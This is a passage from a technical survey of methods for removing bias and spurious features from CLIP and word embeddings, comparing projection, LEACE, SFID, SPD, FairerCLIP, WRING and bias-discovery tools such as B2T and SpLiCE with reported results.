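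Their explanation is that projection changes a word's similarity to "he" and "she" but hardly affects its similarity to most other words. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The labels in these tests came from the he-she direction, so the classifier was predicting a word's old position along that direction from the rest of its vector. The classifier did even better on another set of vectors, which were trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate so that users could drop it. With that coordinate removed, the classifier still reached 96.5% accuracy.

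Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from labelled examples. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects the classifier's weight vector out of the embeddings, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

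A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, but the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors. The failure of one nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that all others will fail.

Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten directions learned by INLP with ten differences between word pairs, such as "woman" and "man". A linear classifier could still recover gender with 80.7% accuracy after they removed the word-pair directions, compared with 54.4% after they removed the INLP directions. The comparison favours INLP because it learns its directions from the same kind of labels that the test uses. Still, removing the word-pair directions left most of the signal in place, even though they came from the same embedding space as the test words. A text direction applied to image embeddings must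 also transfer across the modality gap between text and images.

### Blocking every linear probe

Training classifiers one after another is unnecessary. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding, or equivalently, every embedding coordinate has zero covariance with the group labels.

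If all the groups have the same average embedding, a linear probe trained with any of the usual losses can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. These losses are convex, so the probe's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average embedding, and the probe makes the same prediction from that embedding for every group. If the averages differ, a linear probe trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can use the difference to achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

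Projecting out a text-defined direction therefore blocks every linear probe only if the differences between the groups' average image embeddings lie in the span of the prompts. In the example above, (0.3, 0.4) does not lie along (1, 0), so a linear probe still works.

The theorem covers a linear probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose that, along some direction, half the images with a feature lie at −1 and half at 1, while all images without it lie at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns only a constant guess. But a threshold set by hand at 0.5 would classify 75% of the images correctly if the groups were equally large, and a nonlinear probe could classify all of them correctly.

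LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Let δ be the difference between two groups' averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. For two groups, the formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Like orthogonal projection along δ, this subtracts a multiple of δ, but it uses Σ⁻¹ to adjust the multiple for the uneven spread of the embeddings. A single direction is enough for two groups, and plain orthogonal projection along δ also makes their averages equal. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP, and disturbed words' nearest neighbours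 less.

All these methods require examples labelled with the unwanted attribute, such as photographs marked "water" or "land", whereas a text-defined direction needs only phrases. One could fit LEACE to the embeddings of sentences, whose attributes are known from their wording, but the guarantee would then cover sentences and not photographs. Even with labelled photographs, the guarantee is exact only for those used to compute the averages.

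### Deleting or replacing coordinates

Some methods for CLIP edit individual coordinates of the embedding instead of directions. CLIP-clip, which Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) introduced in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, estimates how much information each coordinate of the image embeddings carries about gender. It then deletes the 100 most informative coordinates from both image and text embeddings. The gender labels take little effort to obtain because Wang and colleagues derived them from captions. An image counts as male if at least one of its captions contains a masculine word and none contains a feminine word.

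Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, object that CLIP-clip judges each coordinate separately and that discarding coordinates can distort an embedding's meaning. A caption generator that takes CLIP embeddings as input also needs all the coordinates. Their method, selective feature imputation for debiasing (SFID), trains a random forest (a set of decision trees) to predict the attribute and finds the coordinates the forest relies on most. SFID then replaces each of these coordinates with its average over images for which the forest's prediction was uncertain.

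*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, tests three assumptions behind SFID, using ViT-B/32 embeddings with 512 coordinates:

- **Different attributes use different coordinates.** Of the 100 most important coordinates for each attribute in FairFace, gender shared 37 with race and 31 with age, while race and age shared 20. Two random sets of 100 would share about 20, so only the overlaps with gender are larger than chance. But even a chance overlap means that editing one attribute's coordinates also changes some that matter for another.
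- **The same coordinates matter in every dataset.** FairFace and FACET shared only 40 of their top 100 coordinates for gender.
- **Replacing the top coordinates removes the attribute.** After SFID replaced 100 coordinates, a linear probe still identified gender with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.7% before.

The last result is unsurprising because a direction usually has small components in many coordinates. If the difference between men and women were spread evenly over all 512 coordinates, deleting 100 of them would leave about 90% of its length.

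### Subspace Projection Debiasing

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* proposes an alternative, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), which uses INLP to find several directions that predict the attribute and then projects out their span. The table shows the accuracy (%) with which a linear probe could still identify the same attribute in FairFace images after this projection.

| Attribute | Untreated | SFID | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions |
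|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 |
| Race | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| Age | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 |

Uniform guessing would give 50% accuracy for gender, 14.3% for race and 11.1% for age, so some information about gender and race remains even after removing ten directions. The age result is harder to judge because the nine age groups are not equally common in FairFace, and always guessing the most common one would score well above 11.1%. Removing ten directions for race also reduced the probe's accuracy for gender to 68.3%, so SPD removes five in its other tests.

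Removing one direction barely affected the probe, and the paper concludes that the information is spread over several directions. For gender, that conclusion depends on which direction one removes. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues implies that removing the difference between the average embeddings of men and women would reduce a linear probe to guessing on the images used to compute those averages. INLP instead removes the probe's weight vector, which also depends on how the embeddings vary within each group, so most of the difference between the averages can remain.

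SPD then computes a neutral average from the embeddings of the images whose attribute is hardest for a random forest to predict. It adds the part of this average that lies in the removed subspace to every projected embedding. Without this step, the embeddings would all be zero along the removed directions, which may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Adding the same vector to every embedding can't restore differences between images along those directions. LEACE achieves something similar by removing only deviations from the overall average μ.

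The benefit in classification was small. On FACET's 52 occupations, adding the neutral average raised accuracy from 50.2% to 51.4% with ResNet-50 and from 51.0% to 51.3% with ViT-B/32, and the gap between genders hardly changed.

The next table compares SPD with SFID on CLIP. The gender gap is the difference between men and women in the share of images classified correctly, averaged over FACET's occupations. Search skew measures how far the top 100 results for gender-neutral captions on Flickr30K depart from the gender balance of the collection. Recall is again for the top five results.

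| Encoder | Treatment | Gender gap (points) | Search skew | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 11.1 | 0.188 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-50 | SFID | 9.6 | 0.141 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | SPD | 9.6 | 0.118 | 81.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | None | 11.6 | 0.172 | 83.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | SFID | 10.2 | 0.074 | 82.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | SPD | 9.9 | 0.070 | 83.5 |

SPD does at least as well as SFID on every measure, but its advantage in fairness is smaller than the reported standard deviations. In images of an occupation generated by Stable Diffusion XL, the average share of the more common gender fell from 83.3% to 81.6% with SFID and to 78.7% with SPD.

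For ViT-B/32, the two methods differ by 26 points in how well a probe can recover gender from FairFace images, but by only about 0.2 points in the gender gap. Greatly reducing leakage therefore does not ensure a similar improvement in the predictions.

### Different biases in images and text

CLIP-clip chooses coordinates from images and deletes the same ones from text. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, tested whether image and text embeddings have the same biases. They measured associations between pairs of groups and pairs of concepts, such as men and women with career and family. In image embeddings, the association between gender and career was statistically significant. In text embeddings, the significant associations were between race and science and between gender and science, and the latter ran opposite to the weak gender-science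 association in images.

Deleting directions from CLIP's embeddings probably reduces accuracy because those directions also contain other information. Zhang and colleagues instead argue that earlier methods reduce accuracy by treating images and text unequally, which damages the match between them. This can't be the cause for orthogonal projection with plain dot products, because projecting one side gives the same scores as projecting both. Deleting coordinates is also an orthogonal projection, so the same applies to CLIP-clip, apart from rescaling. But the mismatch between image and text embeddings does explain why a direction found in one can miss the bias in the other.

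Their remedy, listed as Joint V-L in Han and colleagues' comparison, trains a small network to estimate the biased part of an image or text embedding and subtracts it. One training loss aligns the biased parts of a caption and its image. It compares the caption's biased part with a large set of recent captions and the image's biased part with the corresponding images, then pushes the two sets of similarities to match. Another loss randomly replaces a caption with its counterfactual, such as "male" for "female", and trains the debiased embedding to match images as the original caption did. This makes the two versions more alike while preserving the rest of their content. The method needs face images with attribute labels.

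Zhang and colleagues also propose testing on datasets that the method was not trained on, and combining fairness and accuracy in one score. The score, ABLE, is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and e^(−MaxSkew). For untreated ViT-B/16, an accuracy of 68.3% and a MaxSkew of 0.218 give an ABLE of 73.9%. The table shows their gender results for that encoder after training on FairFace.

| Treatment | MaxSkew, FairFace | MaxSkew, UTKFace | MaxSkew, FACET | ImageNet (%) | ABLE (%) |
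|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.3 | 73.9 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 68.0 | 77.6 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.1 | 73.8 |
| Joint method | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.1 | 78.4 |

The joint method did best on all three face and person datasets, but no method helped much on FACET, whose photographs often show the whole body. Aligning the biased parts mattered more for race than for gender. Without the alignment loss, MaxSkew on FairFace rose from 0.353 to 0.492 for race but only from 0.080 to 0.095 for gender.

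These tests measure search results, not leakage. Zhang and colleagues also plot the vectors that their network subtracts, which cluster by gender, race and age. This shows that the subtracted part contains information about these attributes, but the remaining part could contain it too.

### When leakage matters

A two-class zero-shot classifier's predictions depend only on the dot product of the image embedding with the difference between the class prompt embeddings. If projection leaves a background difference of (0, 0.4) but the class prompts have the same second coordinate, the remaining difference has no effect on the predictions, even though a probe could still identify the background in 97.7% of the images.

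A new classifier trained on the same embeddings learns its own weights, and it will use the second coordinate if that helps to predict the labels. In the Waterbirds training set, it usually would help, because nearly every bird is on its typical background. Zhang and Ré's linear probe on CelebA learned a shortcut from untreated embeddings in the same way. Leakage also matters when someone shares embeddings, because the recipients can train any probe they like.

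In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much LEACE protects shared embeddings. They tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with CLIP and three other encoders, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. They report the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On the images used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the sensitive attribute scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem predicts. On new images, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

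LEACE can also overcorrect if the class and the unwanted feature are correlated. In the Waterbirds training set, 85.2% of the images with water show waterbirds, but only 1.6% of those with land do. Suppose a score is 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird, regardless of background. Its average is 0.852 for water images and 0.016 for land images. LEACE has to make these averages equal, for instance by lowering the score of every water image by 0.836. A waterbird on water then scores 0.164, while one on land still scores 1, so the score now depends on the background. He and colleagues prove that if the class and the feature are correlated, a linear score cannot simultaneously have the same average on both backgrounds, distinguish the classes, and have an average that is independent of the background within each class.

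They found the same effect in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. With an encoder trained only on X-rays, LEACE lowered a linear probe's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, but lowered a neural network's only from 0.918 to 0.897. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC for identifying those with a tube was still 0.771, down from 0.870 before LEACE. A variant that equalises the averages only within each diagnosis left a similar AUC for the tube (0.767) but kept the linear probe's AUC for the diagnosis much higher (0.865). Two other encoders, including BiomedCLIP, showed the same pattern.

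The variant needs labels for both the class and the unwanted feature. Counterfactual prompt pairs have a similar aim but need no labels, because both prompts in a pair name the same class. The differences between the prompts therefore do not depend on how often waterbirds appear on water in a particular dataset. But equalising the prompt embeddings does not guarantee that the average image embeddings will also be equal.

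## What removal changes besides its target

Removing a direction can delete evidence about the class if the class and the unwanted feature overlap in the embedding space. It can also make the model more dependent on biases that nobody named.

### Losing evidence about the class

Suppose the difference between the waterbird and landbird embeddings is a vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6 to the removed direction. Projection deletes a component of length 0.6, leaving a vector of length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If the photographs of the two classes also differ along the original vector, the gap between their scores shrinks more, to 0.8² = 64% of its original size.

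Some of this overlap comes from the choice of prompts. Lian and colleagues point out that the span of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" represents "doctor" as well as gender. For example, let c and g be perpendicular vectors for "doctor" and gender, and let the two prompts be 0.9c + 0.44g and 0.9c − 0.44g. Their sum is a multiple of c, so projecting out both prompts removes "doctor" completely. Projecting out only their difference, 0.88g, leaves "doctor" intact.

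Better prompts can't remove an overlap that exists in the world. Dehdashtian and colleagues call such an overlap intrinsic dependence, as opposed to spurious correlation. Their example is high cheekbones, which they say are more common in men. A cheekbone classifier that ignores everything associated with gender would lose some real evidence.

### FairerCLIP

Their method, FairerCLIP, tries to limit this loss by making the class part of the objective. It learns one function for image embeddings and another for text embeddings. If Z_I and Z_T are the new embeddings, Y is the class and S is the unwanted attribute, training maximises

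$$D(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I D(Z_I,S)+D(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T D(Z_T,S)+\tau_z D(Z_I,Z_T)$$

D measures statistical dependence, including nonlinear relations that a linear probe would miss. The terms with Y preserve information about the class, the terms with S penalise dependence on the unwanted attribute, and the last term keeps images and text aligned. Training alternates between the two functions because the best choice of each has an exact solution when the other is fixed.

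FairerCLIP needs images from the task but can start with CLIP's predictions of the class Y and the attribute S. It updates the class predictions after each round but not the attribute predictions, because the new embeddings contain less and less information about the attribute. Without training labels, worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 rose from 45.3% to 78.1% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 86.1% on CelebA, although tuning the settings required validation images with group labels.

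In the cheekbone test, Dehdashtian and colleagues trained on the true class labels and compared how often the classifier recognised high cheekbones in men and in women. With ViT-L/14, an ordinary linear probe was 84.8% accurate, with a difference of 14 percentage points between the genders. FairerCLIP nearly eliminated the difference and was 83.8% accurate. The zero-shot classifier had a difference of only 2.8 points, but it was 48.8% accurate, about the same as guessing, so the small difference doesn't show that it was fair.

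### How projection enlarges other similarities

Gerych and colleagues show that projection can also increase an embedding's leaning toward features at right angles to the removed ones. Let v be the embedding of a query and Pv its component in the removed subspace, so that v − Pv is what remains. For any other direction d of length 1, the cosine after projection is

$$\cos(v-Pv,\,d)=\frac{v\cdot d-Pv\cdot d}{\|v-Pv\|}$$

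They define bias as the query's cosine with one group's direction minus its cosine with another's. If both directions are perpendicular to the removed subspace, Pv · d is zero for each of them. The numerators stay the same while the denominator shrinks from ‖v‖ to ‖v − Pv‖, which multiplies the bias by

$$\frac{\|v\|}{\|v-Pv\|}$$

If v has length 1 and its component in the removed subspace has length 0.6, the remainder has length 0.8. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 multiplies it by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so a bias of 0.10 becomes 0.125. The factor is 1.02 for a removed component of length 0.2 and 2.29 for one of length 0.9.

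If the other feature overlaps with the removed subspace, projection also deletes part of the bias. Let r be the part of the original bias that comes from Pv. The new bias in this example is then (0.10 − r)/0.8. If r = 0.04, the bias falls to 0.075. If r = −0.04, the removed component had been counteracting the bias, which rises to 0.175. The bias shrinks only if r exceeds 0.02, a fifth of the original bias.

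### What changes the order of search results

The amplification factor of 1.25 doesn't change the order of results in an image search, because it multiplies the query's similarity to every image by the same number. Gerych and colleagues measure bias by the makeup of the top results for each query, so the factor can't explain their measurements.

What does change the order is the loss of Pv from the scores. Suppose a query leans toward women by 0.06 and toward racial group A, as opposed to group B, by 0.02. The collection has equal numbers of images of women and men from each racial group, and projection removes gender exactly:

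| Images | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Women, group A | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Women, group B | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Men, group A | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Men, group B | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Before projection, the top half of the results is all women, split evenly between the racial groups. Afterwards it is all people from group A, split evenly between women and men. The leaning toward group A is still 0.02, but the stronger leaning toward women no longer outweighs it. In a real search, other differences between the images would make the shift less extreme.

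The factor itself matters when a system uses the size of a score. A search that returns every image with a cosine above 0.30 will return more images if all the positive scores grow by 25%. The same growth makes a classifier more confident. With CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, increasing the lead between two classes from 0.02 to 0.025 raises the leading class's probability from 88% to 92%. As with any projection, rescaling the class prompt embeddings can also change the predicted class, and rescaling the image embeddings can change the search order.

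### WRING

WRING (Weighted Rotational Debiasing) avoids the amplification by replacing the component it removes with one of the same length:

$$v' = v - Pv + \|Pv\|\,w$$

Here w is a vector of length 1 in the removed subspace that has the same cosine with every group's direction. Suppose the directions for "indoors" and "outdoors" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query's component in that plane is (0.6, 0). WRING turns it into about (0.42, 0.42), which is equally similar to both and still has length 0.6. The query's total length and its component outside the plane stay the same, so its cosines with all directions perpendicular to the plane do too.

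WRING's rotation removes the differences between the groups' directions completely, just as an ordinary projection of those differences would, because w is equally similar to all the groups and therefore perpendicular to every difference. The rotation also lengthens the component the groups share. Suppose the average images of two groups have a cosine of 0.98 with each other, and a query has cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 with them. Projecting out only the difference leaves the query's shared component at its original length of 0.24, and WRING raises it to 0.26, whereas projecting out both averages deletes it. BendVLM's image step also removes only a difference between averages.

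Gerych and colleagues compared WRING with projection by debiasing one concept and measuring the bias for another. They used gender and race in FairFace and CelebA, and breed and background in Spawrious, a set of dog photographs. Bias is the largest difference, in percentage points, between a group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset. The table shows their results for directions derived from labelled images, averaged over three models, three types of query and both choices of target. The last two columns give the size of the change in the other bias, whether it rose or fell.

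| Dataset | Target bias, untreated | Projection | WRING | Other bias changed by projection | Other bias changed by WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 8.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| CelebA | 13.9 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Spawrious | 22.6 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Both methods reduce the target bias by similar amounts, but projection disturbs the other bias much more. One of the largest changes occurred on CelebA with ViT-L/14 and queries about behaviour, such as "bossy" and "caring". Removing race changed the gender bias by 20.5 points. The untreated gender bias was only 17.7 points, too small to fall by that much, so it must have risen, to about 38. WRING changed it by 0.5. (CelebA has no race labels, so the racial groups came from CLIP's own guesses.)

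Both methods delete the differences between the groups' average images, so projection's extra disturbance must come from also deleting the component the groups share. Gerych and colleagues did not test projection along the differences alone. That test would show whether the rotation adds anything beyond keeping the shared component.

The results also differ by model and by the source of the directions. Projecting out image directions increased the other bias by an average of 27% with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 21% with ViT-B/32 and 5% with the LAION version of ViT-L/14, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points. With text directions, the average change was below 1% for all three models, but those directions had no clear effect on the target bias either. The experiment is therefore good evidence against projecting out average images, but it only weakly supports the claim that removing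 a phrase amplifies other biases.

In *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"* (MIT News, 2026), Gerych says that projection will "inadvertently squish everything around", while WRING is "minimally invasive". That description of WRING fits the people and dog datasets, where directions for different concepts are almost perpendicular, with average cosines of at most 0.03. The average reaches 0.23 in the fourth dataset, which contains product photographs labelled by season, colour and gender. Gerych and colleagues measured how accurately the models retrieved tops and bottoms in this dataset and concluded that WRING consistently maintains accuracy, but their figures include exceptions. Removing colour with image directions lowered accuracy for tops from 81% to 63% in the LAION model. In ViT-B/32, removing season with text directions lowered accuracy for tops from 44% to 14% and raised it for bottoms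 from 26% to 46%.

They also removed gender from CelebA's hair-colour task and measured accuracy for groups defined by other attributes. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%).

| Treatment | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Projection | 78.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| WRING | 80.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 84.2 |

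FairerCLIP improves results the most on gender but also has the largest losses on the other attributes. Its objective includes only hair colour and gender, so training doesn't penalize worse performance on people of a particular age or skin tone. WRING does slightly better than projection on three attributes and slightly worse on skin tone. If the worst group is CelebA's smallest, WRING's advantage on gender is a difference of three photographs.

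### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

A similar pattern occurs in classifiers trained on labels. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that many methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut increase reliance on another. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, training with labels for one shortcut made the accuracy gap for the other 1.2 to 3.9 times as large.

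Li and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect on ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and models learn to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a watermark to the test images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After they retrained the last layer with altered textures to reduce its reliance on texture, the watermark raised accuracy by 36 points. The same happened when they altered backgrounds. But ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the six-point difference is three images.

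Zero-shot CLIP relied less on texture, background and watermarks than a comparable model trained on ImageNet labels, so relying less on one shortcut did not make it rely more on another. A watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 points. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks in LAION, a web dataset used to train some versions of CLIP.

A classifier in training can shift its weight from one shortcut to another, whereas projection leaves a frozen model nothing to relearn. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that relearning isn't necessary. In a simple linear model with independent features, a classifier is right if the evidence from the object, plus the shortcuts that favour the correct class, outweighs the shortcuts that favour the wrong one. Suppose the object contributes 1, the background 1.5 and a second object in the picture 0.8:

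| Group | Before removing the second object | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 1 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Only the second object misleads | 1 + 1.5 − 0.8 = 1.7 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Both mislead | 1 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −1.3 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The classifier relies on the background as much as before, but it now gets the first group wrong because the second object had happened to offset the misleading background. The lowest-scoring group still improves, from −1.3 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy. In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy, and image classifiers with several artificial shortcuts showed the same pattern.

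Worst-group accuracy can therefore hide this kind of damage. The guarantee also assumes that removal deletes exactly the shortcut and leaves the evidence about the object intact. Removing text-defined directions often fails to meet these conditions. With ALIGN on Waterbirds, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy as well.

### Losses in ordinary classification and retrieval

Text-defined removal also affects tasks unrelated to the bias. Han and colleagues measured these effects for Chuang and colleagues' method with ViT-B/16, as part of their argument for debiasing only some queries. Their Flickr tests measure how often the model finds the right match.

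| Test | Untreated (%) | Gender removed (%) | Age removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| Flickr, captions for an image | 96.4 | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| Flickr, images for a caption | 85.5 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

The 3.2-point loss on ImageNet means that about 1,600 fewer of its 50,000 test images were classified correctly. ViT-B/32 lost almost as much, falling from 63.4% to 60.4%. Performance at finding images for a caption barely fell. Removal did not consistently improve fairness. With ViT-B/16, removing gender reduced gender skew on FairFace but increased it on UTKFace, and removing age increased age skew on both datasets.

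Few ImageNet classes have much to do with gender, so the loss of accuracy most likely comes from removing other content in the gender prompts. Removing less of this content seems to preserve more accuracy. Pang and colleagues' projection along the difference between "male nurse" and "female nurse" barely lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

Some of the drop in performance can come from the method used for removal rather than the removal itself. Berg and colleagues found that adding untrained tokens to the prompts lowered accuracy on Flickr retrieval and CIFAR image classification, and that adding more tokens lowered it further. A fair measure of how much their debiasing lowers accuracy therefore compares the debiased model with one that has the same tokens but no adversary.

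## Whether the phrase names the shortcut the model uses

Removing a direction can delete good evidence and disturb other features, so it is worthwhile only if the phrase names something the model relies on. That is a fairly safe assumption for Waterbirds, because the dataset's makers chose the spurious feature. For other data, someone has to find a phrase and then check that the model relies on what it names.

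### Four claims about a feature

Someone who says that flowers are a spurious feature for a bee classifier could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature is plausible | General knowledge, from a person or a language model |
| It is correlated with the class in the data | Counts of how often each class has the feature |
| The embedding encodes it | A probe that recovers the feature from new images |
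| It changes predictions | Different predictions for images that differ only in the feature |

A feature can change predictions only if the embedding encodes it. Otherwise, the claims that a feature is a plausible shortcut, is correlated with the label, is encoded in the embedding and changes predictions are largely independent. For instance, a hospital's mark on an X-ray can change predictions without being a plausible shortcut. In CelebA, gender is correlated with hair colour and CLIP's embeddings encode it, but the zero-shot classifier relies on it only modestly.

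Most tests of text-defined removal instead show a rise in worst-group accuracy, which is only indirect evidence that the model used the named feature. Dai and Joshi's control with a meaningless string suggests that removing almost any phrase can raise worst-group accuracy by shifting the threshold between the classes.

Removing the phrase's direction may also improve accuracy when the phrase names something other than the shortcut. Suppose a classifier relies on water and ignores boats, and the direction for "boat" has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for water. Removing "boat" deletes 0.8² = 64% of the water's contribution to each score. Accuracy on landbirds over water may then rise, and the user may wrongly conclude that boats were the shortcut. If accuracy does not rise, the phrase may still be the right one, since a correct name can give a poor direction.

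### Keywords from misclassified images

One way to find names is to look at a classifier's mistakes. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, call their method B2T (Bias-to-Text). It takes the validation images of one class that the classifier got wrong, describes them with a captioning model, and extracts common keywords from the captions. It then scores each keyword a:

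$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here sim is the average cosine similarity in CLIP between the keyword and a set of images. The two sets are the images of that class that the classifier got wrong and those it got right. B2T needs class labels but no group labels.

For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27 in the waterbird class, while "bird" scored −0.09 (apparently in hundredths of a cosine). The keyword names the opposite of what usually accompanies the class. The classifier misses waterbirds in bamboo forests because it relies on water as a cue. Similarly, B2T finds "man" for blond hair in CelebA, where most blond people are women.

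To validate the score, Kim and colleagues tested it against a measure of how well a keyword's similarity separates correct from incorrect predictions, and found a correlation of −0.95. But both measures compare the same similarities across the same two sets of images, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable.

Two other results are better evidence. Kim and colleagues used the keywords to guess each training image's group, then trained a classifier to do well on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, about the same as with the true group labels (89.9%), which suggests the keywords sorted the images into roughly the right groups. When a classifier was trained with a method that targets the worst group, B2T no longer found the keywords "man" or "bamboo forest", and the score of "beach" for landbirds fell from 2.45 to 1.15. The score of "forest" fell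 only from 2.27 to 1.97.

A keyword that is common among a classifier's mistakes need not name their cause. In ImageNet, B2T found "bee" for images labelled "fly", and the images did show bees, so the labels were wrong. In photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes, it found "hole" for toilet seats, because the classifier did not recognise squat toilets. The highest-scoring keyword in Kim and colleagues' list for landbirds was "seagull", which is a waterbird. The water may have misled the captioning model as well as the classifier.

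Some keywords are more promising candidates for a shortcut. When zero-shot CLIP mistook ants for bees, the images' captions often mentioned flowers. Adding flowers to other pictures of ants could test whether the model relies on them.

B2T also needs a validation set with images that the model misclassifies because of the shortcut. If every waterbird in the set is on water, a classifier that uses the background makes no mistakes for the captioning model to describe. Kim and colleagues add that captioning models may describe medical and satellite images poorly.

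### Concepts that are common in a class

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, look for names without using a classifier. SpLiCE rewrites an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few phrase embeddings. The vocabulary consists of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions. If the columns of C are their embeddings and z is the image embedding, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

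$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, typically leaving 5 to 20 phrases per image. To reduce the modality gap, SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average phrase embedding from each phrase embedding.

Averaging the weights over a class shows which concepts it contains. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small photographs, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". The clothing concepts for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues then checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 photographs of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

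This is good evidence of a correlation in the dataset and suggests that CLIP encodes swimwear, but it does not show that any classifier uses swimwear to recognise women. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) similarly describes SpLiCE as mainly a method for interpreting embeddings.

Bhalla and colleagues tested one concept by editing it. They set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in images from CelebA and converted the edited weights back into embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 88% to 69% for glasses, but only from 97% to 96% for gender. However, the rebuilt embeddings match the originals poorly, often no better than ones built from random vectors, even though they keep much of the zero-shot accuracy. A classifier may therefore behave differently on a rebuilt embedding than on the original.

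### Phrases close to the trained weights

BEE, a method by Păduraru and colleagues, examines the classifier's weights instead of its mistakes. It starts with a zero-shot classifier and trains the weights on labelled images. During training, the weights for "fire truck" move away from the embedding of that name and toward whatever else helps identify fire trucks in the data.

The candidate phrases come from captions of the training images. A language model and a dictionary of word relations filter out phrases that refer to the classes themselves. BEE then scores each remaining phrase c for class k:

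$$s_k(c) = w_k\cdot t(c) - \min_j\, w_j\cdot t(c)$$

Here w is a class's trained weight vector and t(c) is the phrase's embedding. For each class, BEE sorts the phrases by score and keeps those that score above the point where the curve of scores bends most sharply.

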